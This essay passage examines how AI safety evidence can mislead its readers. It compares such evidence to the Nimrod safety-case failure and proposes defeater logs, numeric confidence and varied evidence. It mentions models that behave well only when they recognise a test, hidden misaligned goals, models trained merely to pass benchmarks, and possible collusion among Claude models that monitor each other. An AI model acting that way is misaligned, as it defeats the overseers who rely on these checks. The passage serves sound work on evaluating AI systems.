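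The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006, which killed 14 people, is a well-known example from aviation. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed that it was safe anyway. They missed design flaws behind the accident that they could have found, yet the documents gave the impression that somebody had examined the hazards.

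Interpretability could have the same effect on readers. Pages of feature activations and diagrams look like a thorough examination, even if the search had little chance of finding the problem. Anthropic says it gives its internal studies only modest weight, so the danger may be greater for people who read a summary than for the company's own assessors.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature because companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. They report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

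One remedy is to record every unresolved defeater next to the claim it affects, along with what would settle it. For the experiments on test recognition, the entry might read: "Suppression may not expose hidden misalignment. Try it on models trained to behave well only when they recognise a test." Anthropic cites earlier work by Hua and colleagues that gives the technique some support, but notes that nobody has shown that it applies to the company's own tests. Such an entry would make the doubt harder to overlook when someone summarises the finding. Lin and Liu want research papers to include a section on assumptions, which would serve a similar purpose.

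Authors can also state their confidence in numbers. Anthropic thought its study of Opus 4.6 was "likely" to have caught widespread misaligned goals. If "likely" means a detection power of 60%, a null result reduces a 10% prior probability of such a goal to 4.3%, instead of the 1.1% we saw for a power of 90%. With a number, reviewers could see where they disagree and compare the estimate with results from planted objectives, though the number would not make the judgement more accurate and could suggest false precision.

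Varied evidence also helps, because one kind can reveal problems that another misses. Simulated tests cover more extreme situations than records of real work do, but a model may recognise the tests, a source of distortion that the records avoid. Using both is therefore better than doubling the amount of either. Agreement among related models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person who has read the transcripts independently, because related models may overlook the same things even without colluding. This applies to Anthropic, which uses Claude models to grade and monitor other Claude models and whose August report includes a review by Claude. The company considers collusion between the models unlikely, and for some of its earlier assessments its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves.
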